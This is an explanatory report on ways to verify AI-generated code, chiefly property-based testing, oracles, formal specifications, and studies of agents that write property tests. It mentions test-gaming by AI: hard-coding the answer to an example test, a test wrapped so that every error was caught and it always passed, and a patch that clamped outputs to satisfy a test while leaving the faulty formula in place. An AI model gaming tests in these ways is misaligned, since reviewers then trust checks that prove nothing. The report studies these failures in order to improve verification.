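# Property testing, formal specifications and simulated users as ways to verify AI-generated software

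## Why code review has become the bottleneck, and what could replace reading

Software verification means checking whether a program does what it should. In commercial programming, much of that work has long been done by reading code. In code review, a second programmer reads a change before it enters a shared codebase and either approves it or asks for corrections. This usually happens through a pull request, in which the author submits the change with a description, colleagues comment on it, and someone either merges it into the main code or closes the request without merging.

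Code review works as long as people can read changes about as fast as other people write them. AI coding agents, which are language models that edit files, run commands and submit whole changes on their own, have upset that balance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*). Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if its staff cannot review code as quickly as its model Claude writes it.

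Teams whose agents write code faster than people can review it want evidence that the code is correct without having a person read every line. Some candidate methods come from older research fields, such as property-based testing, model checking and machine-checked proof. Newer ones use language models to operate the software or play the part of its users.

### What happened at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized business-software company as its developers adopted AI. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set engineers the goal of using AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company did not limit token use. The study used company records covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Because developers adopted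 AI at different times, the study could compare each person's monthly output before and after adoption, then subtract the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same.

The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, an increase by a factor of 2.09. How much of this increase AI caused is less certain, because nobody assigned the tools at random. The study's main estimate is that a developer's own adoption and use of AI tools raised output by a factor of about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once in early 2026, and the data cannot show whether AI caused it.

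Whatever the cause, each reviewer faced about twice as many pull requests, because total volume grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61. The company kept up by letting more changes skip human review. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an automated reviewer examined rose from about 19% to about 84%. More of the remaining human review was approval without comment. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, while that reviewer's approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Changes that did get a human review with comments moved no faster than before.

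The researchers interpret their results as evidence against a sudden drop in software quality. Their main measure, the revert rate, is the share of pull requests that undo an earlier one, and it declined slightly. In the week after merging an AI-labelled change, developers were more likely than usual to open a bug fix, but also more likely, by nearly the same margin, to open a new feature. This suggests that they were busier overall rather than fixing problems the change had caused.

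It is hard to conclude more than that from the revert share, because a revert happens only after someone has noticed a fault, traced it to a particular change and decided to undo that change instead of patching it. An invoice that is a cent short produces no revert if no customer queries it. Neither does a security hole that nobody has exploited yet, or a module that works today but that no one will be able to modify next year. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability, and that a growing volume of pull requests dilutes the revert share. Also, if fewer people read the code, fewer can notice what should be reverted.

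Surveys suggest that the company is not unusual, although they rely on developers' self-reports. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents reported having more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common in their projects. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Of these, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the agents, and 51% found it difficult to spot problems in code that looked plausible.

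Survey evidence gives little support to the idea that the obvious remedy, handing the reading to another model, can clear the review queue on its own. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,590 survey responses at a large software company and found no link between using AI for review and having less trouble keeping up with the volume. This result is only correlational, and the most overloaded teams may be the ones that turn to AI review.

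Organisations differ on whether humans should review code. Newman and colleagues quote the company StrongDM's instruction to its agents, "Code must not be reviewed by humans", while the guidelines of the security organisation OWASP and of the Debian project require human review of every pull request.

### What a reviewer checks

Whether anything could replace reading code depends on what reviewers read it for. Google's published account of its own practice describes three approvals that a change needs. Another engineer confirms that the code does what its author claims and that a colleague can understand it. An owner of that part of the codebase confirms that the change belongs there. Someone with a qualification in the programming language confirms that the code follows the language's style and good practice. One person often gives all three. Google says it values review less for checking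 correctness than for ensuring that people can understand the code and that it still makes sense as the codebase grows.

A reviewer looks at behaviour, security, design, readability and fit with the original request, and some of these are much easier to check automatically than others. Behaviour is the easiest, because a machine can tell whether a statement such as "the shares add up to the total" is true of a given run. Security can be only partly automated. A machine can test whether a visitor without a valid login can open a particular record, but no test can establish whether the developers have thought of every way in. Formatting tools can enforce layout, but it takes a reader to see that a variable's name is misleading. No pass-or-fail test exists for a design, which is one reason human review still catches things that checks miss.

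A check can test whether code fits the request, but only after somebody has written the request down precisely enough. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, the most common way of reviewing agent-written code was to compare the output with the requirements, which 63% of respondents did. Inspecting the changed lines followed at 56%, and only 38% relied on automated tests.

### The bill-splitting example

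A very small program is enough to show most of the difficulties. The function `split_bill(total, n)` divides a bill of `total` cents, a whole number, among `n` people. An agent might write it like this:

```python
def split_bill(total, n):
    return [total // n] * n
```

The operator `//` divides and rounds down, so everyone pays the same rounded-down share. A test that splits 900 cents among 3 people gets 300 each and passes. But when the function splits 1,000 cents among 3 people, it returns 333, 333 and 333, which adds up to 999, one cent short.

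The function loses the remainder when `total` is divided by `n`, which can be as much as `n` − 1 cents. For three people, it is wrong on two out of every three totals. The test passed because 900 is a multiple of 3, and people and models tend to pick round numbers like this for examples. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on how precisely developers state what they want, makes the general point that if the developer and the model both forget an edge case, the unit test passes and the code stays broken.

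### Specifications, properties and oracles

*Properties for the People* (Pierce, 2026) starts with a universe of all conceivable behaviours. For a function such as `split_bill`, a behaviour is an input paired with an output. The specification describes the set of allowed behaviours, *S*, and the program produces its own set, *P*. The program meets its specification when everything it produces is allowed, or *P* ⊆ *S*. A behaviour in *P* but outside *S* is a counterexample, such as the input (1,000, 3) with the output (333, 333, 333).

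A specification can be a sentence of English. "Split the bill evenly" marks out a set of allowed behaviours too, but with a blurred edge, and a machine cannot decide whether (334, 333, 333) falls inside it. A property is a sharper thing, a statement that must hold for every valid input. In property-based testing, Pierce explains, it takes the form of an ordinary function that receives a test input and returns true or false. Three properties go a long way for `split_bill`, provided `n` is at least 1 and `total` is not negative:

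- The result is a list of `n` whole numbers.
- The numbers add up to `total`.
- No two of them differ by more than 1.

The agent's code satisfies two of these properties and breaks the one about the sum. Together, the three properties determine how every bill is split, except for the order of the shares. If three people split 1,000 cents, one must pay 334 and the other two 333 each.

Properties matter because of the oracle problem. An oracle is whatever decides whether an observed behaviour is right or wrong. A computer can quickly run `split_bill` on a million inputs, but something still has to determine which of the resulting lists of numbers are correct. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) points out that decades of progress in generating test inputs did nothing to solve this, and that a person has to judge the outputs where no automatic oracle is available.

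Some oracles don't have to be written for each program. A crash or a hang is a fault in almost any software, and fuzzing, which runs a program on random inputs, relies largely on such signs. Kim (2026), in *Happiness U-Curve*, calls these weak oracles. Fuzzing that checks only for crashes and hangs would soon find that the faulty `split_bill` divides by zero and crashes when `n` is 0, but it could run forever without detecting the missing cent. Kim also describes tests of a new authorization system, for which a better input generator cut the effort of building the test engine by 75%, though the team still had to write about 80 property checks by hand.

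An oracle can accept wrong results or reject right ones. Barr and colleagues compare an oracle *D* with a hypothetical ground truth *G* that always gives the right answer. *D* is sound if everything it accepts is right (*D* ⇒ *G*), and complete if it accepts everything that is right (*G* ⇒ *D*). The sum property, used alone, is complete but unsound, because it never rejects a correct split but would accept (1,000, 0, 0). A test that accepts only (334, 333, 333) is sound but incomplete if the order of the shares does not matter, because it rejects (333, 334, 333).

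An unsound oracle is the greater worry with AI-written code, because an agent moves on when a test passes. *TinyMonOS* (2026), an account of an operating system written entirely by AI, gives an example. One of the multiplication instructions was broken, so positions in an array were calculated incorrectly. The array test still passed because it wrote and read the data with the same wrong formula, and so got back what it had stored.

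It therefore matters what an oracle's verdicts are based on. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews 83 studies in which language models write oracles or act as them, and classifies the studies by whether the verdict rests on a written specification, a separate implementation, an earlier version of the program, a person's criteria, or only what the model absorbed in training. In just over half of the studies, the verdict wasn't based on a specification. Oracles based on the existing code catch later changes but not a bug that is already there. If a model wrote tests for the faulty `split_bill` by running it and recording the results, it would record 333, 333, 333 as the expected answer for 1,000 cents.

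### Meeting the specification and having the right one

All of this concerns whether the code meets the specification, which may still not describe what people wanted. If the specification requires only that the shares add up to the bill, code that charges the whole bill to the first person meets it. Even all three properties together don't determine who pays the odd cent, and a restaurant may want it to always be the person who booked the table. Testing against the three properties would not reveal that.

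*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request that sounds clear: remove the duplicates from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, a model will typically write code that keeps one copy of each number and returns 1, 2, 3, 4. A user who wanted every repeated number removed would expect 1, 3, 4. Either reading can be written as an exact specification, and a program can satisfy either one perfectly. Lahiri concludes that the user is the only oracle for whether a specification is correct.

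This limits what automation can take over. A machine can check code against a specification, in some cases for every possible input. It can also help draft the specification, but someone who knows what the software is for has to confirm the draft. Pierce, who welcomes AI help with writing properties, warns against letting AI tools write specifications on their own. A model that misreads a request can put the same mistake into both the code and the specification, and comparing the two won't reveal it. The human share of the work may also be large. According to *The Specification Spectrum*, a complete formal specification for a messy real-world application is often longer and harder to write than the application.

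The methods that could replace some of the reading also differ in how much of a program's behaviour they cover. According to Lahiri, tests cover a finite number of inputs, runtime checks cover whatever happens in actual use, and proofs cover all possible inputs. The table compares the main methods in the same way and includes ordinary example tests for reference.

| Method | What goes in | What it examines | What kind of assurance comes out |
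|---|---|---|---|
| Example test | An input and its expected result | One run of the code | The code is right or wrong on that input |
| Property-based test | A property and a generator of inputs | The code on many generated inputs | A counterexample, or a search that found none |
| Formal specification with machine-checked proof | Code, a specification in a formal language, and usually hints for the proof | The logic of the code, for every valid input | A proof that the code meets the specification, under stated assumptions |
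| Model checking | A simplified model of a system, and properties | The states that the model can reach | A sequence of events that breaks a property, or none in the states explored |
| Deterministic simulation | Real code, with time, scheduling and faults under the tester's control | Many runs with different timings and failures | A failure that the tester can replay exactly, or a search that found none |
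| Testing agent | Running software, a goal, and often imitations of outside services | The software as an AI agent operates it through its interface | A record of the run and a verdict on it, sometimes from another model |
| Simulated user | A product or design, and a description of a kind of person | The reactions of a language model playing that person | A prediction of how such people might react |

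## How property-based testing works

To write a property-based test, a developer supplies a property and a generator, which produces valid inputs at random. A testing library then runs the code on a hundred or more of these inputs and reports any that break the property.

*QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) introduced the method as a Haskell library of about 300 lines. One of its examples is a function that reverses a list. Reversing two joined lists should give the same result as reversing each one and joining them in the opposite order. Given a version of this property with the order wrong, QuickCheck found a counterexample in one test, the lists [2] and [−2, 1]. *How to Specify It!* (Hughes, 2020) cites a Wikipedia list of more than 50 later versions in 36 programming languages. The examples below use the syntax of Hypothesis, the best-known version for Python.

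### One test from start to finish

This is a Hypothesis test for `split_bill`, the function that loses the remainder:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(total=st.integers(min_value=0, max_value=100_000),
       n=st.integers(min_value=1, max_value=20))
def test_split_bill(total, n):
    shares = split_bill(total, n)
    assert len(shares) == n
    assert sum(shares) == total
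    assert max(shares) - min(shares) <= 1
```

The `@given` lines contain the generator, which Hypothesis calls a strategy. It produces bills of 0 to 100,000 cents and groups of 1 to 20 people. The lower limits express the precondition that the bill is not negative and the group has at least one person. The developer chose the upper limits, and the test will never try a larger bill or group. The three assertions check the three properties of a correct split listed earlier.

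The test contains no expected result, because nobody knows in advance which bills Hypothesis will draw. This is useful when an agent writes the code, because an agent that can read an example test can pass it by returning 300, 300, 300 whenever it sees 900 and 3. *Hypothesis-awkward* (2026) points out that nobody can fit an implementation to inputs that don't exist until the test runs. If the property is too weak, though, an agent can still pass the test with incorrect code.

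By default, Hypothesis runs the test on 100 inputs. The faulty `split_bill` fails whenever `n` does not divide `total` exactly, which is about 82% of the time if all permitted bills and group sizes are equally likely. Suppose the first failure is a bill of 61,327 cents for 14 people. Everyone pays 4,380 cents, and the shares add up to 61,320. That is a genuine counterexample, but the numbers are awkward to reason about. Hypothesis therefore shrinks it, which means that it looks for a simpler input that still fails. The search might go like this:

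| Input tried | Sum of the shares | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 61,327 cents, 14 people | 61,320 | Fails; starting point |
| 0 cents, 14 people | 0 | Passes, so Hypothesis rejects it |
| 1 cent, 14 people | 0 | Fails, so Hypothesis keeps it |
| 1 cent, 1 person | 1 | Passes, so Hypothesis rejects it |
| 1 cent, 2 people | 0 | Fails, and nothing simpler does |

The developer sees only the last line, as `Failing test case: test_split_bill(total=1, n=2)`. Two people split one cent and each pays nothing, so one cent is unaccounted for. The smallest input can also be misleading. Here, a developer might conclude that the function fails only when there are fewer cents than people, but it fails on every bill that doesn't divide evenly.

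Many libraries leave part of this work to the user, who has to write a shrinker, a function that turns a large input into smaller ones. For *Property-Based Testing in Practice* (2024), Goldstein, Cutler and colleagues interviewed developers at the trading firm Jane Street. One said, "I hate writing shrinkers". Another explained that a shrinker can easily produce invalid inputs, which make the test fail for the wrong reason.

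Hypothesis avoids the problem by shrinking the random choices behind an input instead of the input itself. MacIver and Donaldson (2020) call this method internal reduction in *Test-Case Reduction via Test-Case Generation*. `split_bill` needs only two choices, the total and the number of people. A more complicated input comes from a longer sequence of choices. Hypothesis edits that sequence, runs the generator again, and keeps the new input if the test still fails. It prefers shorter sequences and, among sequences of equal length, smaller values near the start.

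In MacIver and Donaldson's example, a program crashes on lopsided trees. The generator builds each tree by flipping a coin at every point to choose between a branch and a leaf. Hypothesis reduced a failing tree from 25 coin flips to 7, the fewest that can produce a lopsided tree. Each reduced input is one the generator could have made, so if the generator makes only valid inputs, the reduced inputs are valid too. The search stops when none of its edits helps, so in other cases the final input may not be the smallest possible.

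The last step is to replay saved failures. The Hypothesis developers show this with a test of whether *x* + *y* equals *y* + *x*. The sixteenth input, −10.0 and `nan`, failed because `nan` ("not a number") does not equal even itself. Hypothesis shrank the pair to 0.0 and `nan`, saved it, and tried it first on the next run. Hypothesis' *Replaying failed tests* advises against relying on saved failures alone, because upgrading the library or editing the test can invalidate them. A line such as `@example(total=1000, n=3)` above the test makes Hypothesis try those values on every run.

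### Choosing properties

A property can be correct and still let wrong programs through. This test checks a sorting function:

```python
@given(st.lists(st.integers()))
def test_sort(xs):
    ys = my_sort(xs)
    assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(ys, ys[1:]))
```

The assertion checks that no element in the output is greater than the next. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar test to illustrate a partial oracle, which checks only part of what makes a result right. A sorting function that loses elements passes this test, as does one that always returns an empty list. To catch these errors, the test must also check that the output contains the same elements as the input, each the same number of times.

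Most useful properties belong to a few families. One is the invariant, a condition that an operation must preserve. Hughes's main example is a binary search tree, which stores keys so that every key to the left of a given key is smaller and every key to the right is larger. Inserting or deleting a key must preserve that order. Hughes notes that checking the order alone is far from sufficient, because a program whose every operation returned an empty tree would pass.

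A round-trip property checks that applying an operation and then its inverse returns the original value, as in `decode(encode(x)) == x`. These properties are short and easy to spot, but they miss mistakes that cancel out. For example, the array test in *TinyMonOS* was a round trip that wrote and read its data with the same wrong formula.

Another option is to compare the code with a second implementation, which can be slow as long as it is obviously right. For `split_bill`, the second implementation could hand out the bill one cent at a time:

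```python
def split_slowly(total, n):
    shares = [0] * n
    for cent in range(total):
        shares[cent % n] += 1
    return shares
```

The test sorts both lists of shares and checks that they match. Hughes warns against repeating the original code in the test, since any misconception in the code is then likely to appear in the test too. When an independent version of the code exists, comparing results with it is often the easiest kind of property to write. It was the most common kind at Jane Street, where 17 of 30 interviewees used it. De Oliveira, Corgozinho and colleagues classified 367 Hypothesis tests from open-source projects by hand in *Property-based testing in Python* (2026). The most common kind, at about 30%, compared results with a trusted implementation, while 17% checked an invariant and 14% made a round trip. These percentages are approximate because the two people classifying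 the tests agreed only moderately before they settled their differences.

A metamorphic relation links the outputs for two related inputs, and a tester can check it without knowing either output in advance. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had a language model write properties and gave it the example sin(π − *x*) = sin(*x*). For `split_bill`, adding `n` cents to the bill should raise every share by one cent. The faulty version satisfies this relation because it loses the same remainder both times.

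Some faults appear only after several operations in a row. Stateful testing generates sequences of operations and applies each one to the real system and to a simple model of it. In Hypothesis' *Stateful tests*, the system is a database that stores data on disk, and the model is a Python dictionary. Hypothesis saves and deletes values in both and checks that their contents still match. If the developer disables deletion in the model, Hypothesis reports a failing sequence of five steps: create a key, create a value, save it, delete it, compare. The developer can also declare an invariant, a condition that Hypothesis checks after every step. For example, in an app that keeps a running restaurant tab, the amount paid plus the amount owed should always equal the total, in whatever sequence guests arrive, order and pay.

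### How much a clean run proves

Suppose that a share *p* of the inputs a generator produces would trigger a fault. One random input misses the fault with probability 1 − *p*, and *N* independent inputs all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance of finding the fault is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

The faulty `split_bill`, with *p* at about 0.82, would almost certainly fail within a few inputs. A version that failed only when the bill was a multiple of 1,000 cents would be much harder to catch, because *p* would be about 1/1,000.

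The same reasoning limits what a clean run can show. If all *N* inputs pass, the true failure rate *p* could still be above zero. The probability of all *N* passing is (1 − *p*)^*N*, and setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The bound is close to 3/*N* once *N* is more than a few dozen (the 3 comes from −ln 0.05 ≈ 2.996).

| Inputs tried | Chance of finding a fault that affects 1 input in 1,000 | 95% upper bound on the failure rate if all pass |
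|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 26% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 0.03% |

A test that runs the default 100 inputs will usually miss a fault that affects one bill in a thousand. De Oliveira and colleagues found that when developers set the number of inputs themselves, the most common choice was 10.

The bound applies only to the generator's distribution, and only a proof covers every input. Ten thousand clean runs with groups of up to 20 people are no evidence about a group of 21. If real customers mostly split round sums, they could also see a far higher failure rate than the test measures. The formula also assumes independent draws, and Hypothesis's draws are not quite independent. For example, in the printed run of the addition test, the first ten values of *x* all lie between −0.07 and −0.05.

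More than one input in a thousand will trigger many faults. Ravi and Coblenz (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, planted small faults in 40 projects and varied the number of inputs. Of the faults that property-based tests found, they found 76% within the first 20 inputs. This excludes faults that no test found, which are likely to include those triggered by the fewest inputs.

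### Where it breaks down

A test can fail even when the code is correct. If the generator for `split_bill` allowed `n` to be 0, Hypothesis would soon report a division by zero. That failure is a false alarm unless the function is supposed to handle a bill split among zero people.

False alarms can also come from the generator. Hughes planted a bug in the function that inserts keys into a search tree, so that it sometimes stored a key twice. The generator built its trees with the same function, so it produced invalid trees. As a result, the tests for deleting keys and merging trees also failed, although both operations worked. Hughes recommends adding a separate property that every generated tree is valid, and fixing the generator first if that property fails.

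When parts of an input must satisfy a constraint, a test can pass without having tried many useful cases. Claessen and Hughes tested a function that inserts a number into an ordered list, with the order as a precondition, so QuickCheck discarded every unordered list it generated. In one run, it reached its limit of 1,000 candidates after only 64 valid tests. In another, which completed 100 tests, 49 of the lists were empty, 32 had one element and only 19 were longer. A random list of *k* different numbers is in order with probability 1/*k*!, which is 1 in 120 for five numbers and about 1 in 3.6 million for ten. The remedy is a generator that builds valid inputs directly, for example by sorting a random list.

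Custom generators of this kind can take some thought to write. Naziri and colleagues describe a test for a function that averages numbers over groups of computing devices, where every device must belong to exactly one group. Randomly drawn groups almost never meet that condition, so the generator gives each device a random label and groups devices by label. De Oliveira and colleagues examined 213 questions about Hypothesis on the programming forum Stack Overflow and found that data generation was the largest topic, accounting for 37% of them.

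A generator can also meet every precondition and still rarely produce the interesting cases. One of Hughes's properties inserts a key into a tree and then looks up a randomly chosen key. The two keys match in only about 3.3% of cases, so only about three of every 100 inputs test whether the tree can find the key it just stored. Hughes adds a second test that always looks up the key that was inserted.

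Other faults stay hidden because the program does not reveal the relevant behaviour. For example, Cronie, which runs commands on Linux machines at set times, does not show how it has interpreted a line of its timetable. Naziri and colleagues found that a test has to exceed one of the program's limits to reveal that interpretation.

Property-based tests also check only the properties someone wrote down. A version of `split_bill` that takes ten seconds per bill or writes every customer's spending to a public file would still satisfy all three properties.

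### How fuzzing differs

Fuzzing looks mainly for crashes and often chooses inputs differently from property-based testing. Coverage-guided fuzzers record which parts of the program each input reaches. When an input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and changes it slightly to make more inputs.

Coverage-guided fuzzing helps find faults that purely random inputs would almost never trigger. Suppose a program crashes only if a file starts with four particular bytes. The chance that a random file starts with them is about 1 in 4.3 billion. If the program checks the bytes one at a time, each correct byte leads to new code, so the fuzzer can find them one by one in thousands of attempts instead of billions.

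At Jane Street, developers ran property-based tests on individual modules while they worked, with time limits of 50 milliseconds to 30 seconds. They ran fuzzers on larger systems for hours or days, and one forgotten fuzzer ran for a year and a half. If each input takes a millisecond, a 50-millisecond run has about a 5% chance of finding a fault that affects one input in a thousand.

Fuzzing and property-based testing find different faults. Naziri and colleagues ran two fuzzers and a set of model-written property-based tests on the compilers GCC and Clang. The fuzzers found 23 and 4 crashes, the property-based tests found 4, and none overlapped. Across all the programs in the study, most of the bugs the property-based tests found were wrong results, which a search for crashes would have missed.

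### Why developers use it or avoid it

The interviews at Jane Street are the most detailed account of how professionals use property-based testing, but they are probably biased in its favor. Nearly all the interviewees were experienced users, only two described themselves as critical of it, and the interviewers were researchers in the field, as Goldstein and colleagues acknowledge.

A third of the interviewees said that property-based tests had found bugs that other methods had missed. Experiments with planted faults offer mixed support for this. Ravi and Coblenz found that the average property-based test caught about 50 times as many planted faults as the average unit test. But *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) examined four modules in which property-based tests caught only 3 of 366 planted faults that the existing hand-written tests had missed, although each property-based test caught between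 6 and 33 times as many faults as a hand-written one. In those modules, a few properties caught much of what many examples caught, but they added little to an already thorough suite.

Properties also gave reviewers less to read. Eighteen of the 30 interviewees said properties were useful in code review, where a short property can show what a program is meant to do. One said, "I really dread seeing 10,000 lines of tests", and found it easier to trust code after reading the property it had passed.

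The main obstacle was finding a property to test. Sixteen interviewees said that writing specifications slowed them down, and one said the most common way to fail was not knowing what to test. Finding properties was hardest for code with hidden internal state or connections to the outside world. Several interviewees also found writing generators tedious, and many preferred to have a tool derive them from the program's data types. Developers usually turned to property-based testing after noticing an obvious property, rather than deciding to use it and then searching for one.

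Once a test passed, the developers often left it alone. Eleven of the 30 admitted that they did not think as hard as they should about whether their tests were effective. One recalled a bug that reached published code because the generator never produced the case they had in mind. But seven had planted bugs in their own code to see whether the tests would catch them, and eight had looked through a sample of the inputs their generators produced.

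## Property tests written by language models

Many of the developers at Jane Street found that the hardest part of property-based testing was thinking of a property. Documentation contains many properties, in sentences such as "returns a sorted list", and a language model can turn these into tests. *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (2023) tried this with three models and the documentation of 40 Python functions. The best model, GPT-4, produced correct tests for 21% of the properties in the documentation. The models wrote these tests without running them, so they could not detect when a generator produced invalid inputs or a test checked a property that the function did not guarantee. Coding agents can run a test, look at what failed and try again.

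### An agent that looks for bugs in existing code

Maaz and colleagues built an agent of this kind out of a long prompt for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The user names a Python file, module or function, and the agent works through six steps:

1. It works out what kind of target it has.
2. It reads the source code and documentation.
3. It proposes properties that the code claims to have, and reads the code that calls each function to learn which inputs the function expects.
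4. It writes a Hypothesis test for each property.
5. It runs the tests and examines the results.
6. It reports the failures that it considers genuine, each with the test, the shrunk input, a script that reproduces the failure and, if possible, a patch.

Much of the prompt is meant to prevent false alarms. The agent may test a property only if evidence in the code, its comments or its callers supports it. When a test fails, the agent checks whether the failure happens every time, whether a real caller could supply that input, and whether the code is really supposed to have the property. If any answer is no, it revises the test and runs it again. The prompt also tells the agent to prefer a generator that leaves out some valid inputs to one that produces invalid ones, so the agent will miss some bugs but raise fewer false alarms.

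One of the bugs was in a toolkit for Amazon's cloud service, in a function called `slice_dictionary` that cuts a dictionary into smaller pieces. The agent reasoned that putting the pieces back together should give the original dictionary. Hypothesis shrank the failing input to a dictionary with two entries, cut into pieces of one entry each. The function returned the first entry twice and omitted the second, because it went back to the start of the dictionary for every piece. The toolkit's maintainers accepted a fix.

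The agent must also check that a passing test is meaningful. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes a test that passed because the agent had wrapped it in code that caught every error, including the test's own failures. The agent noticed, removed the wrapper and found a bug. But it missed the same flaw in its test of whether a date library puts Easter on a Sunday. As written in the published bug report, that test would pass whatever date the library returned.

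The agent's patches need checking too. NumPy, Python's main numerical library, has a function that draws random numbers from the Wald distribution, which contains only positive numbers. The agent found that the function sometimes returned negative numbers when the mean was very large, and it suggested replacing them with zero. This patch would have passed the agent's test, which only required that no number be negative, but it would not have fixed the rounding errors in the formula that produced the negative numbers. Maaz and colleagues instead rewrote the formula, which cut the relative error by nearly ten orders of magnitude.

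### How many of the reports were right

Maaz and colleagues ran the agent with Claude Opus 4.1 on 100 Python packages. They chose 30 by hand, half of them from Python's standard library, and drew the other 70 at random from the 5,000 most downloaded. The agent tested 933 modules and wrote 984 bug reports, at a total cost of $5,474.

Two of the researchers then judged a random sample of 50 reports. They considered 56% to be valid bugs (95% confidence interval 42% to 70%) and 32% to be both valid and worth reporting to the maintainers. The sample came from the 80% of reports that a model had scored highest, so the share of valid bugs among all 984 reports is probably lower.

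The two raters often disagreed before they discussed their scores. Their kappa was 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Even with the code, the failing input and the agent's argument, they found it hard to tell whether many of the reports described a bug.

Ranking the reports helped a lot. The researchers used what they had learned to write a 15-point scoring guide, and Opus 4.1 scored every report with it. Of the 21 reports with full marks, 18 were valid and 17 were worth sending.

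Maaz and colleagues estimate a cost of $9.93 per valid bug by applying the 56% rate to all the reports. On the same assumption, a bug worth reporting cost about $17. Neither figure includes the cost of human review. Later in the project, three outside experts spent an average of one hour per bug reviewing the most serious reports, and the researchers checked them again before filing anything. An hour of an expert's time costs far more than $10, so confirming a bug accounts for most of the total cost.

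Some of the false alarms arose because the agent misunderstood what the code was meant to do. The web library requests has a class called `LookupDict`, built on Python's ordinary dictionary. The agent tested whether it behaved like a dictionary and reported a bug when it did not. A user had made the same complaint in 2022, and the maintainer had replied that the class was not meant to work like a dictionary. In the Easter report, the library returned dates that were not Sundays for some years, but its maintainers also said this was intended, because the function was using a different calendar.

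These figures show how often the agent's bug reports were correct. Nobody knows how many bugs the 933 modules contained, so the figures can't show how many the agent missed.

### Compilers, databases and other large programs

Python libraries suit this approach because a test can call their functions directly. Naziri and colleagues tried the same agent, now with Claude Opus 5, on ten programs in five domains: deep learning libraries, databases, system software, compilers, and engines that serve language models. Most of these programs instead take text in a specific language, such as a database query or a C program. The researchers changed 32 of the prompt's 290 lines. For three of the domains, they also wrote a small piece of code that runs the program and returns its output, and the agent wrote everything else.

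One test checked the scheduling program cronie, in which `*/2` in the day-of-week field means every second day starting from Sunday. A job with that setting should not run on a Monday. The agent read the manual, wrote its own 92-line model of the timetable rules, and compared the times the model produced with those cronie listed. For a period starting on a Sunday, cronie also listed midnight on Monday.

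Naziri and colleagues filed 180 bug reports. Maintainers have confirmed 109 of them and rejected 3, and the rest await an answer. Of the confirmed bugs, 65 were new. The other 44 were duplicates of independent reports made too late for the model to have seen them in training. Only 24 of the 180 reports were for crashes, hangs or uncaught exceptions, and the rest were for wrong results.

The low rejection rate is largely due to filtering. A model first discarded the failures it judged to be false alarms, and the researchers then read and reproduced each remaining candidate before filing it. In a separate experiment, they randomly sampled 30 of the agent's unfiltered test failures and found that 9 (30%) were real faults.

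Over 12 hours, the agent's tests reached 73% to 79% as many branches (alternative routes through a program's code) as the best specialised fuzzer on the two compilers, and 85% as many on the database PostgreSQL. These comparisons favour the fuzzers, which ran on the whole program while the agent tested 30 features of each. On PyTorch, a deep learning library, the agent's tests reached more branches than either fuzzer.

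Of the properties, 78% came from documentation and 14% from source code. This is encouraging because a property taken from documentation can contradict the code. The exception was the engines that serve language models, where 38% of the properties came from code. A model classified where each property came from, and a second model agreed with it in 75% of a sample.

One of the three lessons Naziri and colleagues draw concerns programs, like cronie, whose behavior is hard to observe. To find out whether cronie had read a line as a setting or as a job, the agent wrote a file with 1,000 settings, the maximum allowed, and put the line after them. If cronie reported an error, it had read the line as the 1,001st setting. This worked, but the agent had to know about a limit unrelated to the property.

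Another lesson is to keep the agent's bug reports as well as its tests. While testing a PyTorch function, the agent reported a failure, but its final test no longer generated the inputs that caused it. Someone who saw only that test pass would have concluded that the function was fine.

Language models could extract properties from documentation, and fuzzers could then check them. Naziri and colleagues have not tried this.

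### How much the property itself is worth

A model can also look for broken properties without writing property-based tests. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using a model to find logic bugs, which are violations of rules the software should follow. In agentic code review, the model reads the code, looks for possible bugs and tests whether they are real. In an informal correctness proof, it argues in ordinary language that the code follows its rules, which can expose a step that doesn't hold. The other two methods combine a model with an older tool, either fuzzing or symbolic execution, which treats inputs as unknowns and solves for values that would make the program take a particular path.

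The test set consisted of 21 known bugs in four open-source projects, nine of them in the database SQLite. As Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws in macOS, Linux*, explains, the model received the code from before the fix and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. It got credit for a bug if one of those inputs produced different results before and after the fix. In blind trials, it had to work out for itself which rule the code was breaking. In informed trials, the researchers told it the rule. These were the results for Claude Mythos 5, with three runs per bug:

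| Method | Bugs found, blind | Bugs found, informed |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution with a model | 0 | 2 confirmed, of 13 the model had found by reading |
| Fuzzing with a model | 0 | 1 |

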